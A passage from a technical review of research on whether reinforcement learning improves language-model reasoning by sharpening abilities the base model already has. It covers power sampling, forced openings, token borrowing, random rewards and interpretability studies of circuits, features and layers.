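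On MATH500, power sampling recovers about 87% of the GRPO gain for both Qwen models. Low temperature alone recovers most of that, 67% for one model and 54% for the other. Power sampling's large lead over GRPO on HumanEval with Phi-3.5-mini is mainly due to GRPO having damaged that model's programming. Power sampling also avoided the usual loss of coverage. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH500, its pass@k stayed above GRPO's for every k greater than 1 and matched the base model's at large k.

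Zhang and colleagues found much smaller gains. Their baseline already sampled at a temperature of 0.6, so their measured gains exclude the improvement that a lower temperature brings. On MATH-500, power sampling added 2.4 to 3.5 points for three base models, or 18–27% of the RL gain. On AIME it brought no consistent gain. It scored 9.58% on the 2024 exam, against 10.00% for ordinary sampling. On the 2025 exam it scored 13.75% against 9.58%, but always choosing the most probable token scored about the same, 13.33%.

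Difficulty is a likely reason. Power sampling helps when correct responses are already more probable than wrong ones, and a model that succeeds on a tenth of its attempts probably gives wrong responses a higher probability on most problems. The sampler also raised the share of AIME responses that ended in repetition from 6.7% to 13.1%, perhaps because repeated text is easy to predict and so has a high probability.

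Other groups have made the method faster. *Power-SMC* (2026) reports a version that runs 7 to 40 times faster and matches or beats the original in 13 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark. Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Where You Struggle*, concentrate the rewriting on positions where the model's entropy is high, because sharpening changes little elsewhere. When Zhang and colleagues tried a similar restriction on AIME, pass@1 was 9.84% and pass@16 fell from 30.00% to 24.17%. Better targeting may save computation without making correct responses more likely.

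### The first word of the response

After training, Zhang and colleagues' model nearly always began its answers with "Alright, I have this problem". The base model began in many different ways, often by calculating immediately. When the researchers forced the base model to begin with "Alright", pass@1 rose to 13.23%, a recovery rate of 35%. Forcing it to begin with "Alright, I" gave only 11.61%.

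Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) found much larger effects in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*. They looked for short openings that a base model was already fairly likely to write and, without using an answer key, chose the one after which its answers to 30 training problems agreed with each other most. For Olmo-3-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, the chosen opening was a full stop, a blank line and the word "Okay". It raised pass@1 on MATH-500 from 42% to 78%, compared with 75% for the model's RL-trained version. Openings made from random tokens scored between 27% and 47%.

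RL had raised the probability of the same opening from 0.14 to 0.65. When Wang and colleagues gave both models identical preceding text, the models' predictions differed most at the first two tokens and very little afterwards. The base model also matched the trained model's accuracy on MATH-500 when it continued from openings the trained model had written. Nearly all of RL's gain on this benchmark seems to come from learning to start differently.

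The next table compares the two studies. The last row is from Zhang and colleagues, and the others are from Wang and colleagues. A recovery rate above 100% means that the opening did better than RL.

| Model and benchmark | Base | With opening | After RL | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B, MATH-500 | 42.2 | 77.9 | 75.0 | 109% |
| Olmo-3-7B, AIME 2024 | 12.0 | 23.3 | 35.2 | 49% |
| Olmo-3-7B, AIME 2025 | 11.8 | 22.7 | 30.0 | 60% |
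| Qwen3-14B, MATH-500 | 72.2 | 86.6 | 86.8 | 99% |
| Qwen3-14B, AIME 2024 | 10.1 | 30.0 | 26.6 | 121% |
| Qwen3-14B, AIME 2025 | 7.6 | 21.3 | 21.9 | 96% |
| Qwen3-4B, MATH-500 | 54.9 | 71.5 | 75.4 | 81% |
| Qwen3-4B, AIME 2022–2025 | 10.0 | 13.2 | 19.3 | 35% |

Part of the gap comes from the benchmark. For Olmo-3-7B and Qwen3-4B, an opening recovers most or all of the gain on MATH-500 but much less on AIME, where the model can still make many mistakes after a good start. The model also matters, since Qwen3-14B recovers all of the gain on both benchmarks. A larger model may carry out long reasoning more reliably once it has begun. Its RL version is also easier to match, because it trained for only 300 steps on MATH questions, while Zhang and colleagues trained for 460 steps on harder ones.

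The prompt and the token limit differed as well. Qwen3-4B-Base scored 71.1% on MATH-500 without a forced opening in Zhang and colleagues' tests, about what it scored with one in Wang and colleagues' tests. Zhang and colleagues' prompt may therefore have already provided much of the gain that the opening gave in the other study. Wang and colleagues also allowed 31,744 tokens per response, nearly four times as many as Zhang and colleagues, so long reasoning had more room to finish. No experiment has yet varied these factors one at a time.

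Wang and colleagues traced the effect of "Okay" to Olmo's training data. In mid-training, a late stage of pretraining on selected text, Olmo had learned from reasoning generated by other models, and 83% of those examples began with "Okay". The researchers replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout a sample of this data and repeated the mid-training. When forced to begin with "Chicken", the new model scored 37.2% on MATH-500, compared with 2.4% for a model trained on the unedited sample. "Okay" worked because it had preceded careful reasoning in the training data, regardless of its meaning.

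This helps explain why sharpening works so well for some models. Olmo's developers had already trained it to imitate long-form reasoning, and RL only had to make such reasoning its usual response to mathematics problems. Wang and colleagues found no effective opening for Llama-3.1-8B, and other researchers have reported limited gains from RL on that model.

### Borrowing a few of the trained model's tokens

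The most successful of Zhang and colleagues' interventions uses both models. At each position where the base and trained models rank different tokens first, it uses the trained model's top-ranked token. Otherwise it samples from the base model. The two models disagreed at about 4% of positions, and using the trained model's tokens there raised pass@1 on AIME to 18.44%, a recovery rate of 90.5% (95% confidence interval: 77% to 109%). On MATH-500, the recovery rates for three pairs of models ranged from 87% to 107%.

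Responses written this way averaged 6,217 tokens, so four percent amounts to roughly 250 borrowed tokens per response, and each one changed the text that the base model continued from. The responses were nearly twice as long as the base model's own, which averaged 3,248 tokens, and almost as long as the trained model's.

Every response began with "Alright", a token borrowed from the trained model. The later borrowed tokens added 5.2 points beyond the gain from "Alright" alone. Some of this could have come from replacing a random draw with a fixed choice. To check, the researchers forced "Alright" and then used the base model's top-ranked token wherever the two models disagreed. This reached 14.74%, so the remaining 3.7 of the 5.2 points depended on which tokens the trained model chose.

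*Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (Akgül, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) found the same sparseness in four pairs of Qwen models on MATH-500. The trained model's top token differed from the base model's at 1.0–4.1% of positions. Where they differed, the trained model's top token ranked second on average in the base model. It fell outside the base model's top five at no more than about one position in 800. The differences occurred where the base model was least certain, with entropy 8 to 13 times as high as elsewhere.

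When Akgül and colleagues replaced the base model's tokens at these positions with the trained model's, accuracy matched the trained model's exactly. This match is unsurprising because they always took the top-ranked token. The base model already produced the trained model's token wherever the two models agreed, and the researchers inserted it everywhere else, so the result was practically a copy of the trained model's response. Random alternatives at the same positions brought no improvement, which is more informative because it shows that the choice of token matters as well as its position.

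Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026) provide a better test in *Sparse but Critical*, because they sampled at random and swapped tokens in both directions. They swapped a token wherever the two models' predictions differed by more than a set amount. On AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-32B scored 8.2% and its SimpleRL version about 25%. Inserting an average of 38 of the trained model's tokens into each base response raised the base model to the trained model's score. Inserting 29 of the base model's tokens into each of the trained model's responses lowered the trained model to the base model's score. The stronger DAPO version required more swaps, about 280 to raise the base model to 44% and 173 to bring the trained model back down.

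The swapped-in tokens that ruined the trained model's responses were mostly reasonable in context, and a human reader would often have considered them interchangeable with the tokens they replaced. Accuracy changed gradually as the number of swaps grew, which suggests that the gain accumulates over many small choices. Meng and colleagues also found that DAPO had changed some predictions the base model was confident about, so RL does more than settle cases where the base model was undecided.

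Akgül and colleagues then tested whether a model could learn these choices cheaply. Their method, ReasonMaxxer, samples 20 responses to each of 50 problems that the base model sometimes solves. It then makes the tokens at uncertain positions more likely if they came from correct responses and less likely if they came from wrong ones. Qwen2.5-7B trained this way averaged 47.2% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 41.0% and 48.5% for two RL-trained versions. The training cost about $5, compared with an estimated $600 and $6,300 for the RL-trained versions.

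Akgül and colleagues call the method RL-free. It omits GRPO's repeated rounds of fresh sampling, but it weights responses by the same kind of advantage and relies on the same checked answers. The result is good evidence that these gains require little training, and so is the finding that training on a single example can bring large improvements. But the result doesn't show that the base model could make the right choices without any information about which answers were correct.

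### Why inserting "Wait" by rule fails

In Zhang and colleagues' study, the trained model wrote "Wait" about 5.7 times per response, compared with 0.3 times for the base model. In one response, the model added two counts to get a total, and a borrowed "Wait" led it to check whether it had counted anything twice. These observations suggest, but don't establish, that RL works by making the model pause and check more often. If it does, a simple rule could do the same.

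The researchers tried several rules for inserting "Wait" into the base model's responses. Forcing it whenever the model started a new section heading just after a formula lowered pass@1 from 10.00% to 4.48%. Forcing it whenever it was among the model's five most probable tokens gave a pass@1 of 6.25%, and all 282 responses that received six or more of these insertions were wrong. Forcing it after an "Alright" opening reduced accuracy to 0.26%.

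A fixed rule interrupts sound reasoning as readily as faulty reasoning. Reflective words were also a tiny part of what the trained model contributed. On problems the base model had failed 16 times, about three-quarters of the tokens borrowed from the trained model in successful responses were ordinary changes of wording, and less than 3% were pause and opening words. A rule that responded to signs of a mistake might do better, but Zhang and colleagues did not test one.

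### Higher accuracy without lower coverage

Borrowing tokens also separates higher accuracy from lower variety, two effects of RL that usually occur together. Zhang and colleagues drew at least 256 responses per problem from each source. The table gives pass@k (%) on the 120 AIME problems.

| Source of responses | k = 1 | k = 16 | k = 64 | k = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, base | 10.3 | 31.0 | 43.3 | 61.6 |
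| Qwen3-4B, after RL | 19.8 | 39.4 | 51.9 | 61.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, borrowed tokens | 19.0 | 41.7 | 54.7 | 67.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, base | 19.8 | 38.6 | 50.2 | 68.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, after RL | 28.3 | 50.1 | 57.4 | 66.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, borrowed tokens | 27.2 | 51.7 | 58.3 | 72.5 |

The trained models lose their lead over the base models by 256 attempts, as in Yue and colleagues' experiments. The combination keeps nearly all of the gain at one attempt and solves the most problems at 256. For Qwen3-4B, the combination leads the trained model by 6.1 points (95% confidence interval 0.8 to 11.0). Its lead over the base model is less certain, because the interval for that lead just includes zero.

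Mixing whole responses from the two models doesn't have the same effect. When Zhang and colleagues took 92% of responses from the trained model and the rest from the base model, which gave the same pass@1 as borrowing tokens, pass@256 was only 61.5%. The benefit came from combining the models within each response. Running both models at every step takes a lot of compute, so the method is more useful for studying RL than for generating answers. But it shows that the trained model's useful choices can work without its full loss of variety, and that its own coverage understates how useful those choices are.

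### Whether the base model could make the same choices

Success with token replacement doesn't show that the base model would have found the borrowed tokens alone, because the trained model chooses them using whatever it learned from RL. Advocates of sharpening often cite the method as evidence that the base model already has the ability, since the base model writes 96% of the text and usually ranks the borrowed tokens among its top few candidates. But it may still not pick those tokens without the trained model's help.

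The base model's chance of writing a correct solution depends heavily on how many of its choices are decisive, because success rates multiply across steps. If it makes each decisive choice correctly half the time, it will get ten right about once in 1,000 attempts and 20 right about once in a million. The roughly 250 borrowed tokens in each response include many harmless changes of wording, and nobody has counted the decisive ones. The 4% figure could therefore reflect either ordinary sharpening or a solution that the base model would almost never write.

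The base model provides some information about where its choices matter. Zhang and colleagues trained a small classifier to predict, from the base model's uncertainty alone, where the predictions of the base and RL-trained models would differ most. Given one such position and one other position, the classifier ranked the right one higher about 97% of the time. Choosing the token is harder, and using the base model's own first choice where the models disagreed brought little improvement. Zhang and colleagues caution that their results do not establish that RL creates lines of reasoning unavailable to the base model.

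### Rewards that carry no information

Other experiments train the model with rewards that carry no information about which answers are right. In 2025, Shao, Li and colleagues assigned rewards at random. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, this raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for rewards based on correctness. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse, and the gains largely vanished on AIME 2025.

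One explanation of the gains from random rewards is that GRPO's clipping strengthens the model's existing habits. Without clipping, random rewards should teach the model nothing, because they don't depend on the response and so the positive and negative advantages cancel out on average. With a typical clipping limit of 20%, an update stops pushing a token up once its probability has risen by a fifth. A token with a probability of 0.1 reaches that limit at 0.12, but a token at 0.9 would have to reach 1.08, which is impossible. Clipping therefore restrains rare tokens more than common ones. One habit of Qwen2.5-Math-7B is writing code to work through problems, which often helps. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) likewise finds that random rewards with clipping mainly change the model's entropy.

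Others suspect contamination, meaning that the model's training data included the test questions. When given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest for 54.6% of the problems, while Llama-3.1-8B did so for 3.8%. On a benchmark free of contamination, only correct rewards gave stable gains. Training with random rewards may therefore have made memorised answers easier to retrieve. Qwen's developers have acknowledged that contamination is possible because the training and test questions in MATH are so similar.

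A third group argues that the bias from clipping is too small to matter and that random rewards can help strong models outside the Qwen family. *Checking the Checkers* leaves the question open because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) reports that the prompt matters even when the reward is random. Training on meaningless strings of tokens had very different effects depending on whether the strings came with an instruction to solve a mathematics problem. The instruction can bring out useful behaviour, which some of the random updates then reinforce.

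These findings are a reason for caution about any intervention that needs little or no training and was tested on Qwen models and MATH-500. Power sampling, for instance, favours highly probable text, and memorised solutions are highly probable. That could account for some of Karan and Du's success with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, though not for their gains with Phi-3.5-mini. Contamination is a less likely explanation for the RL gain that Zhang and colleagues studied, because the largest rise, from 9.8% to 22.9%, came on the 2025 exam, the newest of the four. If training had mainly helped the model recall old exams, scores should have risen most on the oldest one.

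## What changes inside the model

Forced openings and borrowed tokens change what a model writes but don't show how the model computes it, and two models can produce similar text in different ways. Researchers have therefore compared the weights and internal activity of models before and after RL, often to test the claim that RL strengthens a model's reasoning circuits. A circuit is a set of connected components in the network that together carry out an identifiable computation, such as adding two numbers.

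The claim can mean several things. Suppose a base model has a circuit that checks a sum the model has just written. RL might strengthen that circuit in the ordinary sense, by making it more accurate or giving it more influence over the next token. RL might instead improve the triggering, so that the model uses the unchanged circuit at better moments. Or the base model might have no such circuit, and RL might build one.

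A new circuit would be the clearest internal evidence that training created a new ability, while strengthening existing circuits or triggering them at better times fits better with the claim that training sharpens old ones. These internal changes don't correspond exactly to the two claims, because a model that only learns when to check its work could start solving long problems it had almost never solved before.

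### What would count as a strengthened circuit

To get good evidence that RL strengthens a component, researchers would disable it at several points during training. This should harm correct reasoning more than disabling a random component of the same size, and the difference should grow as training continues. It should also grow on problems unlike the training problems, since the component might otherwise serve only a particular answer format or type of question.

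A component can appear more important after training only because the model's accuracy has risen. If disabling it halves accuracy both before and after training, a base model that scores 20% loses 10 points and a trained model that scores 80% loses 40, even though the proportional effect is the same.

A rise in a component's activity is weaker evidence. The rise may occur because the model now writes longer responses or formats them differently, and the component may not affect whether the answer is right.

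### How researchers look inside

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and a block called an MLP, which transforms the information at each token separately. Every head and MLP adds its output to a running total, which later layers take as input. The numbers that pass through the network are called its activations.

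Attribution estimates how much each connection between components matters. The direct way is to remove a connection and measure the change in the model's loss, which is its prediction error on a chosen text. A large model has too many connections for that, so edge attribution patching estimates all the changes at once from gradients:

change in loss ≈ −⟨∇_H L, O⟩

Here O is what the earlier component adds to the later component's input H, and L is the loss. The result is an estimate of how a small intervention would change the loss, which may have little to do with whether the reasoning is correct.

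Activation patching is an intervention in which researchers run the model on one problem, replace some of its activations with those from a second problem, and check whether the model now gives the second problem's answer. If it does, the replaced activations carried information that determines the answer.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) makes activations easier to interpret. It is a small network that learns to rewrite each activation vector x as a sum of a few directions from a fixed dictionary:

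x ≈ Σ z_f · d_f

Most of the strengths z_f are zero for any one token. Researchers label each direction d_f, called a feature, by looking at the text where it is active. They can then "steer" the model by adding the feature to the model's activations, or "ablate" the feature by removing it.

Low-rank analysis looks at the weights. It takes a matrix of weight changes ΔW and splits it into simple parts, ordered from largest to smallest:

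ΔW = Σ σ_i · u_i · v_iᵀ

Each part has a size σ_i, responds to one input pattern v_i, and produces one output pattern u_i. If the largest part alone reproduces the effect of training, the useful change was simple.

### Stronger and more varied activity

*Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry* (Zhang, Hao and colleagues, 2025) applied edge attribution to four pairs of models with about 7 billion parameters. The second model was trained with GRPO or PPO in three pairs and with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) in the fourth. DPO trains on pairs of responses, one marked as better, and relies much less than GRPO or PPO on fresh samples from the current model.

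The researchers averaged the size of the attribution scores over all connections. When they scored the first part of each response, up to half the average length, the average size of the scores rose by 2% to 20% for the DeepSeek and Mistral pairs, depending on the benchmark. The scores also became more varied. On GSM8K, their entropy rose from 0.14 to 0.32 for the DeepSeek pair and from 0.17 to 0.27 for the Mistral pair. For the DPO pair, the average size fell slightly on GSM8K and on a set of college mathematics problems, and the variety of the scores changed inconsistently.

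Zhang, Hao and colleagues attribute the difference to sampling, since GRPO and PPO train the model on many of its own attempts. That is plausible, but they tested only one DPO pair, which used a different starting model and different data from the others.

These results are correlational. The loss measured how well each model predicted its own text, and the researchers used only questions that both models answered correctly, which excluded every question where training changed whether the answer was correct. The DeepSeek pair also comes from *DeepSeekMath*, where RL did not improve pass@k, so activity can evidently become stronger and more varied without any increase in coverage.

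### How much of the network changes

*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared ten models before and after RL or preference training. It counted a weight as unchanged if its stored value had moved by no more than 0.00001, and found that between 68.5% and 96% of each model's weights were unchanged. The figure for DeepSeek-R1-Zero was 86%, even after thousands of training steps. Supervised fine-tuning left only 6–15% of weights unchanged.

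The researchers then tested whether the remaining changes were enough. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model with PRIME, an RL method that also rewards intermediate steps, and noted which weights had changed. They then repeated the training from the same starting model with all other weights frozen. The second model scored 72.2% on MATH500, compared with 69.8% for the first, and every weight in the two models matched to within 0.0001.

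Training the frozen weights was therefore unnecessary, but Mukherjee and colleagues could identify them only after a full training run. The changed weights are spread through nearly every matrix in the network. "Subnetwork" here means a set of weights, and nobody has shown that they carry out a particular computation.

RL may not be the main reason that so few weights change. When Mukherjee and colleagues used SFT to train a model on its own correct responses, 91% of the weights stayed the same. When they used DPO on responses unlike the model's own, only about 7% stayed the same. Training on text that the model was already likely to produce seems to visibly change fewer weights, whatever the algorithm.

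Rounding hides many of the small changes RL makes to a model's weights. Models usually store weights in bfloat16, a format that keeps only two or three significant digits. According to *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026), RL produces gradients for most weights, but a change smaller than about 1/256 of a weight's value disappears in rounding. For a weight of 0.02, the smallest change that survives rounding is about 0.00008. If each step moves the weight by 0.000001, it takes about 80 steps in the same direction to change the stored value.

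*The Path Not Taken* (2025) reports that most of the apparent sparsity disappeared at a higher learning rate. It also reports that visible updates occur in much the same places across datasets and training methods, so rounding isn't the whole explanation. The pretrained model seems to influence where RL changes it. This is consistent with RL reusing existing structure, but it doesn't show what that structure does.

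### One dominant direction

In *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025), Cai, Cao and colleagues found that the useful part of the change is simple. They took each matrix of weight changes from an RL-trained model, kept only its largest part, and scaled that part up to the size of the full change. Adding the result to the base model gave, on average, over 99% of the trained model's accuracy. The same procedure worked much less well for SFT and distillation, whose weight changes were 10 to 100 times larger.

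The 99% figure is the simplified model's accuracy divided by the fully trained model's, so it slightly overstates how much of the gain the simplified model keeps. If training raises accuracy from 70% to 75%, the unchanged base model scores 93% on this measure, and a model that scores 99% has recovered 85% of the gain. Still, the simplified model sometimes beat the fully trained one, so it clearly keeps most of the gain.

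The dominant direction also changed steadily during training, so Cai and colleagues could predict the final weights from early checkpoints. This made training up to 2.5 times faster while keeping more than 96% of the final performance.

Mukherjee and colleagues had found that the weight changes were almost "full-rank", meaning they contained nearly as many independent parts as a matrix can hold. The two findings are compatible because rank counts every part, however tiny. A matrix with one part of size 10 and 99 parts of size 0.1 has a rank of 100, but the first part makes up 99% of its squared size. Rounding probably adds many small parts.

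A change with a single part has a simple effect. For an input x, it adds

σ₁ · u₁ · (v₁ᵀx)

to the matrix's output. In other words, it adds a fixed pattern u₁ in proportion to how strongly another pattern v₁ is present in the input. This resembles a switch, and it would suit a model that is learning when to use an ability it already has. But there is one such change in every matrix, with several matrices per layer, and many simple changes in sequence can perform a complicated computation. Cai and colleagues changed the weights directly, so their evidence that these directions produce the gain is causal. It doesn't show whether the directions trigger old circuits, strengthen them or form new ones.

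### Attention heads that appear during training

Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, looked for new circuits among the attention heads. They used attribution to find the most important connections in each model, and called a head "emergent" if it belonged to the trained model's circuit but not to the base model's. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B once with SFT and once with GRPO on the same mathematics data, and repeated the analysis every 100 training steps.

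SFT added many attention heads to the circuit, and most of them stayed until the end of training. GRPO added far fewer, and these entered and left the circuit as the reward rose and fell. Park and colleagues conclude that GRPO mostly makes better use of existing pathways. In Llama-3.2-1B, however, GRPO added many more heads after step 500. They suspect that this model had more to learn because it started with weaker mathematical skills, but they describe the link as correlational.

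An emergent head isn't necessarily new. It existed in the base model, and a small rise in its importance could have lifted it above the cutoff. Park and colleagues also found the circuits by contrasting typical base-model openings, such as "To determine", with typical reasoning-model openings, such as "Okay, so I have this problem". Some of the heads may therefore only control style, such as how a response begins.

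Strengthening or weakening the heads had mixed results. The researchers took heads that had emerged early in GRPO training on GSM8K and changed their strength in the starting model. Making them 30% stronger raised the model's MATH score from 56 to 60 but lowered its AIME 2024 and AMC scores. Halving their strength raised MATH to 63 and AMC from 38.5 to 42.1, but lowered AIME from 13.3 to 3.3, a drop of three questions out of 30. In a distilled 7-billion-parameter model, disabling the emergent heads raised the AIME 2024 score from 40.0 to 53.3.

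These heads clearly affect the output, but the results do not support a general role in correct reasoning. If the heads formed a strengthened reasoning circuit, weakening them should have lowered scores on most benchmarks.

### Knowing when to use a step

The best evidence for better triggering comes from Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*. They tried to rebuild a trained model's ability by steering its base model, in three stages:

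1. They trained a small SAE on the average activations of sentences in the trained model's reasoning. It sorted the sentences into 5 to 15 categories, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal.
2. For each category, they searched for a vector that would push the base model toward the trained model's next token when added to its activations.
3. They let the base model write. Wherever the two models preferred different tokens, the SAE read the trained model's activations, chose a category, and the corresponding vector steered the base model.

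The table shows the percentage of the accuracy gap between the base and trained models that this steering closed. The ORZ models come from Open-Reasoner-Zero, a project that applied RL directly to Qwen2.5 base models.

| Trained model | Training | GSM8K | MATH500 | Other MATH problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORZ-0.5B | RL | 83.0 | 95.3 | 107.4 |
| ORZ-1.5B | RL | 71.3 | 82.7 | 88.3 |
| ORZ-7B | RL | 87.8 | 49.7 | 49.1 |
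| ORZ-32B | RL | 93.6 | 59.8 | 49.2 |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | Distillation | −3.0 | 5.7 | −8.5 |
| R1-Distill-8B | Distillation | −3.4 | 1.2 | −5.5 |
| R1-Distill-14B | Distillation | 22.2 | 18.3 | 15.4 |
| R1-Distill-32B | Distillation | 31.8 | 14.8 | 12.5 |
| QwQ-32B | SFT, then RL | 29.1 | 14.3 | 16.3 |

Steering closed an average of 76% of the gap for the RL models, but only about 8% for the distilled models. In the RL models, it affected only 5–12% of tokens. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that RL mainly teaches a model when to use reasoning steps it already knows, while distillation teaches it new ones.

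They also tested whether each part of the method was necessary, using the 1.5B and 32B RL models. The full method closed about 77% of the gap on GSM8K and MATH500. Choosing categories at random closed 20–28%, and replacing the vectors with random ones made the base model worse. Steering at random positions closed 28% for the 32B model and made the 1.5B model worse. The type of step and its timing both matter, which would not be the case if the method only gave the model a general push toward careful reasoning.

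Like borrowing tokens, this method depends on the trained model, because that model's activations determine each category and its tokens shaped the vectors. But about a dozen vectors can't store the answers to thousands of problems, so the base model must supply much of the ability to solve them.

The result is also weakest for the 7B and 32B models on the two sets of MATH problems, where steering left about half of the gain unexplained. RL might have strengthened or built circuits there, or a richer set of vectors might have closed the gap. Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge the same uncertainty for the distilled models, since the method may have missed vectors that exist. All four RL models also came from one project and one family of base models.

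### Formatting and arithmetic

In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) followed individual features through training. Separately trained SAEs produce different dictionaries, so a feature in one checkpoint has no obvious counterpart in the next. They therefore trained one SAE on activations from the base model and all its checkpoints together. Their main model was Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, with 13 checkpoints over 600 steps of GRPO.

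About ten of the 12,288 features changed substantially. Those that grew were active on arithmetic symbols, mathematical delimiters and breaks between steps, while those that shrank were active on the objects and units in a problem or on connecting phrases. About 86% of the total growth came in the first 50 training steps.

Many of the new successes came from giving the answer in the requested format. Du and colleagues scored each response strictly, requiring both the right answer and the requested format, and leniently, requiring only the right answer. They also took the features that had grown and added them to the base model's activations.

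| Model | Strict accuracy | Lenient accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 5.0% | 27.5% | 9.2% |
| Base with steering | 19.2% | 33.3% | 60.0% |
| After RL | 17.5% | 30.8% | 53.3% |

Steering these features reproduced the effect of RL, which shows that they control the format. But this short RL run hardly improved lenient accuracy, and the differences in that column are within the margin of error, so the experiment provides little evidence about how RL improves reasoning when it does. After 2,000 more steps, lenient accuracy did rise, from 30.0% to 40.8%.

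The same study comes closest to finding a strengthened circuit. Du and colleagues identified a small set of arithmetic features that were active in the base model's rare correct responses and that RL had amplified across several mathematics benchmarks. Removing these features from the trained model cut its lenient accuracy from 35.8% to 24.2% on GSM8K and from 20.8% to 11.7% on MATH-500, while removing a set of formatting features changed accuracy by less than one percentage point. The arithmetic features had almost no effect on tests of logic or general knowledge.

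These features stayed active as the trained model wrote a response but gradually faded in the base model. This suggests stronger or more sustained use of something the base model already had. Steering the base model to keep the features highly active raised accuracy by only 6 points, compared with about 34 from RL, so the features must depend on other computations that steering did not supply.

The evidence has two gaps. The reported ablations removed the features from RL-trained models, which shows that those models need the features, but not that they need them more than the base model does. The results were also inconclusive for models with 3 and 7 billion parameters.

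### Reasoning or patterns in the prompt

Mathematics problems are so varied that it is hard to say which concepts a model should represent. Nagar and Tan (2026), in *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, used tic-tac-toe instead, because a computer can list all 5,478 legal positions and the best moves in each. They used GRPO to train three models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters. The trained models chose a best move 27–76% of the time, compared with 0.4–8% for the starting models when forced to use the required answer format.

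The researchers then used probes to test what the models' activations contained. A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property, such as whose turn it is, from the activations. Before RL, probes could identify the turn and the stage of the game perfectly. They could partly identify the strategic situation, such as a need to block, and which boards were rotations or reflections of each other. RL did not improve any of these results. This agrees with the finding on arithmetic errors in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*.

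Training did change which information stood out. In the middle layers of the largest model, a sparse autoencoder analysis separated boards by stage of the game 8.5 times as strongly after training. Separation by strategy and symmetry remained weak. Nagar and Tan conclude that RL taught the models to rely more on information already explicit in the prompt. The models' behaviour partly supports this. The best model's accuracy dropped from 73% to 44% when the board appeared as a text diagram instead of a description, and the models made matching moves on mirrored or rotated boards only slightly more than half the time.

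The probes provide evidence against new concepts only at the last token of the prompt. The models wrote out their reasoning after that, so they might have worked out a threat or a block while reasoning without representing it beforehand. Nagar and Tan acknowledge this limit and note that they tested only a fixed list of concepts.

Activation patching showed more clearly where the model's move is determined. The researchers paired 100 boards with others that had different best moves, and replaced the activations at the answer position with those from the paired board. After patching at layer 25 of 28, the model gave the paired board's best move in 66 cases, compared with 10 without patching and 12 with activations from an unrelated board. Patching at layers 13, 17 and 21 had no effect. Changing the prominent turn feature in the middle layers did not change the answer either. The experiments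 therefore did not show that the features RL reorganised most visibly determine the move.

### Whether depth matters

Some layers matter much more than others for mathematics, and RL doesn't seem to change which ones. In *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training*, Nepal, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) disabled one layer at a time in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, and in instruction-tuned, distilled and RLVR-trained versions of both. Scores on GSM8K and MATH500 fell by as much as 60–80% when they disabled layer 23 in the Qwen models, or layer 15 or 18 in the Llama models. On a test of factual recall, the largest drops were 10–30%, and no single layer stood out. The critical layers for mathematics were the same in every version of each model.

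This is causal evidence that RL leaves the broad organisation of mathematical reasoning in place, and it counts against a new circuit forming in previously unimportant layers. It doesn't show whether RL strengthens existing circuits or triggers them better, because both would leave the same layers critical. A new circuit could also form inside an important layer, since each layer contains many attention heads and thousands of other units.

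Studies disagree about which layers RL changes most, partly because they measure different things. Mukherjee and colleagues found that the changed weights were spread evenly across the layers, while *Sparsity Curse* (2026) reports that most were in the middle layers. Cai and colleagues found that changes in the MLPs of middle and later layers tracked accuracy most closely. Du and colleagues found that features changed most near the output, where the largest change was almost five times that in layer 6.

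Changes in late activations can come from changes to earlier weights. Each layer adds to a running total that it passes to the next, so a small adjustment in the middle of the network may become conspicuous only near the end. Late layers also turn the model's internal state into particular tokens, which may be why so many of the features Du and colleagues found there concerned formatting.

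## Whether the answer changes with scale and with tool use

Most of the evidence on both sides comes from models with 1 to 32 billion parameters that answer one question at a time. Researchers rarely know exactly what these models learned in pretraining. The effect of RL might differ in a model with more pretraining, in a much larger one, or in one that can act, see the result and try again.

### Chess from pretraining onwards

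Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, built chess models from scratch to control what the models learned. They pretrained models of ten sizes, from 5 million to 1 billion parameters, on human games from the website Lichess, after removing every game that contained a position from their puzzles. The training data consisted only of chess moves.

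The researchers then used SFT to teach the models to reason in moves. They had a pretrained model continue the game from each puzzle position in many ways, joined these continuations into a reasoning trace, and used the best one as the answer. For RL, they used GRPO on puzzles with a single correct line of play. A model earned a reward of 1 if it found every move in the line and 0 otherwise. The experiments covered 36 combinations of pretraining and RL, with models of four sizes from 20 million to 680 million parameters.

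Pass@1 kept rising during RL at every model size. Pass@16 rose sharply at first in the smallest model, but in the larger ones it stayed nearly flat and sometimes fell slightly. For those larger models, spending compute on more pretraining often raised pass@16 more than spending the same amount on RL. However, 16 attempts are a weak test of coverage. Yue and colleagues had found much the same pattern in language models.

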